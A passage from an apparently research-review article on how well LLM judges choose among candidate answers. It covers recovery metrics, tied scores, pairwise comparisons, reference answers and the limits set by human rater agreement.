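| Judge's verdict, best to worst | Expected quality of the choice | Pairs in the right order | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tied | 0.74 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
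| 0.90 and 0.70 tied, then 0.69, 0.68 | 0.80 | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.70 | 5 of 6 | −27% |
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.90 | 3 of 6 | 100% |

The third verdict is a nearly perfect ranking, but the answer ranked first is worse than a random pick. The fourth has half the pairs in the wrong order, although the best answer is ranked first.

The example also shows how the overall correlation can look good. We can add a second, harder question whose answers are worth 0.30, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. If the judge gives all four answers to the first question 80 points and all four to the second 20, the correlation between its scores and the true values is 0.96, because the first question got better answers. But its recovery is zero, because it gives every answer to the same question the same score.

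In the real data, differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. Including an obviously bad answer to each question raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, so a test with easy candidates can make a judge look much better than it is at choosing among good ones.

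The size of the problem varies by judge. On a shared sample of 500 questions, recovery was 69.4% for GPT-5.2, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing data set and notes that they are only a proxy for true quality, so these figures partly measure how well each judge agrees with that proxy.

### Tied scores and direct comparisons

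Ties caused much of GPT-5's difficulty. It gave two answers to the same question equal scores in 67% of cases. It rarely declared a tie in the direct comparisons of 7,000 pairs described earlier, and recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparisons. Both figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, but the two methods judged the same pairs, so the improvement doesn't come from a difference in the pairs.

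Direct comparison is less clearly helpful with four answers. In a smaller test, the judges compared every pair among four answers and a program combined the verdicts. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The judges saw each of the six pairs once, in only one order, so position bias may have contributed to the lower recovery. The test covered 100 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and only 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also nearly four times as high as in the main experiment, so the two sets of questions must have differed in some important way.

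Better use of the scale can also prevent ties. Subramanian had judges score 16 answers to each of 300 problems with checkable solutions. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 of the 16 answers shared the top score, depending on the judge. On a scale from 1 to 100, with an instruction to give different answers different scores, only 2 to 4 did. Claude Opus 5.5 then chose a correct answer for about 91% of the problems, up from 67%. Since 47.5% of the answers were correct, recovery rose from 38% to 82%.

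Breaking ties helps only if the judge can tell the answers apart. On 500 questions, Landesberg had GPT-5 score each answer five times and averaged the scores. This reduced ties for first place from 99% of questions to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### How good are judges when answers can be checked?

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from tasks with definite answers. Subramanian found that, with reasoning, Opus 5.5 was right on 94.7% of JudgeBench pairs and GPT-5.6 on 93.1%. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 67% of JudgeBench pairs.

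Weaker judges can be nearly as accurate as stronger ones if they have a correct answer to compare with. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer to each problem, 11 of 14 typed decision models were right on 90–93% of JudgeBench pairs. Without the reference, the best of them reached only 85%. The method works poorly when many different answers are acceptable. On questions that tested precise instructions, one small model's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

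Judges also do well when the criteria are specific. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of factual recall, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label as human annotators for 90–93% of answers (kappa 0.82–0.88). It was slightly more generous than the annotators but ranked the four tested models in the same order. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

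### How much do people agree on open-ended answers?

When people disagree about which answer is better, no judge can match all of them. Suppose a share $m$ of people would choose the more popular answer in a pair. The best a judge can do is choose that answer, which matches a random person with probability $m$. Two random people agree with probability $a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Solving for $m$ gives the limit

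$$m = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

MT-Bench raters agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties didn't count, so a judge could match a single rater's vote at most 89% of the time. The true limit is lower if raters disagree more on some pairs than on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% is close to this limit if the labels are individual votes. This would also explain why better judges improve so little on MT-Bench. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 was 14 points more accurate than Claude Haiku 5.5 on JudgeBench but less than one point better on MT-Bench, where both agreed with people about 83% of the time.

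Agreement is often much lower on more subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people chose the same argument as more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, which limits any judge to about 67% agreement with one person. The study's judge matched the majority vote on 72.0% of pairs, but this isn't directly comparable to the 67% limit because a majority is more predictable than one person. A fairer test replaced one person at a time with the judge. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the person it replaced had.

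In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly responses endorsed limits on human rights, and they gave the same score to only 56% of the responses. GPT-4.1 matched one rater's scores 80% of the time and the other's 62%. Expert preferences can be harder to predict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority verdict of three LLM judges matched that of three experts on 69.2% of 100 samples, with a kappa of only 0.30.

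In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges scoring legal analyses agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (alphas of 0.41 and 0.09), but each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own that differs from human judgment. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it first appears, because an average of three people who agree so little is itself unreliable. Even a judge that knew the true average opinion of all such annotators would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of these three. More annotators would be needed to tell whether the judges or the human scores are at fault.
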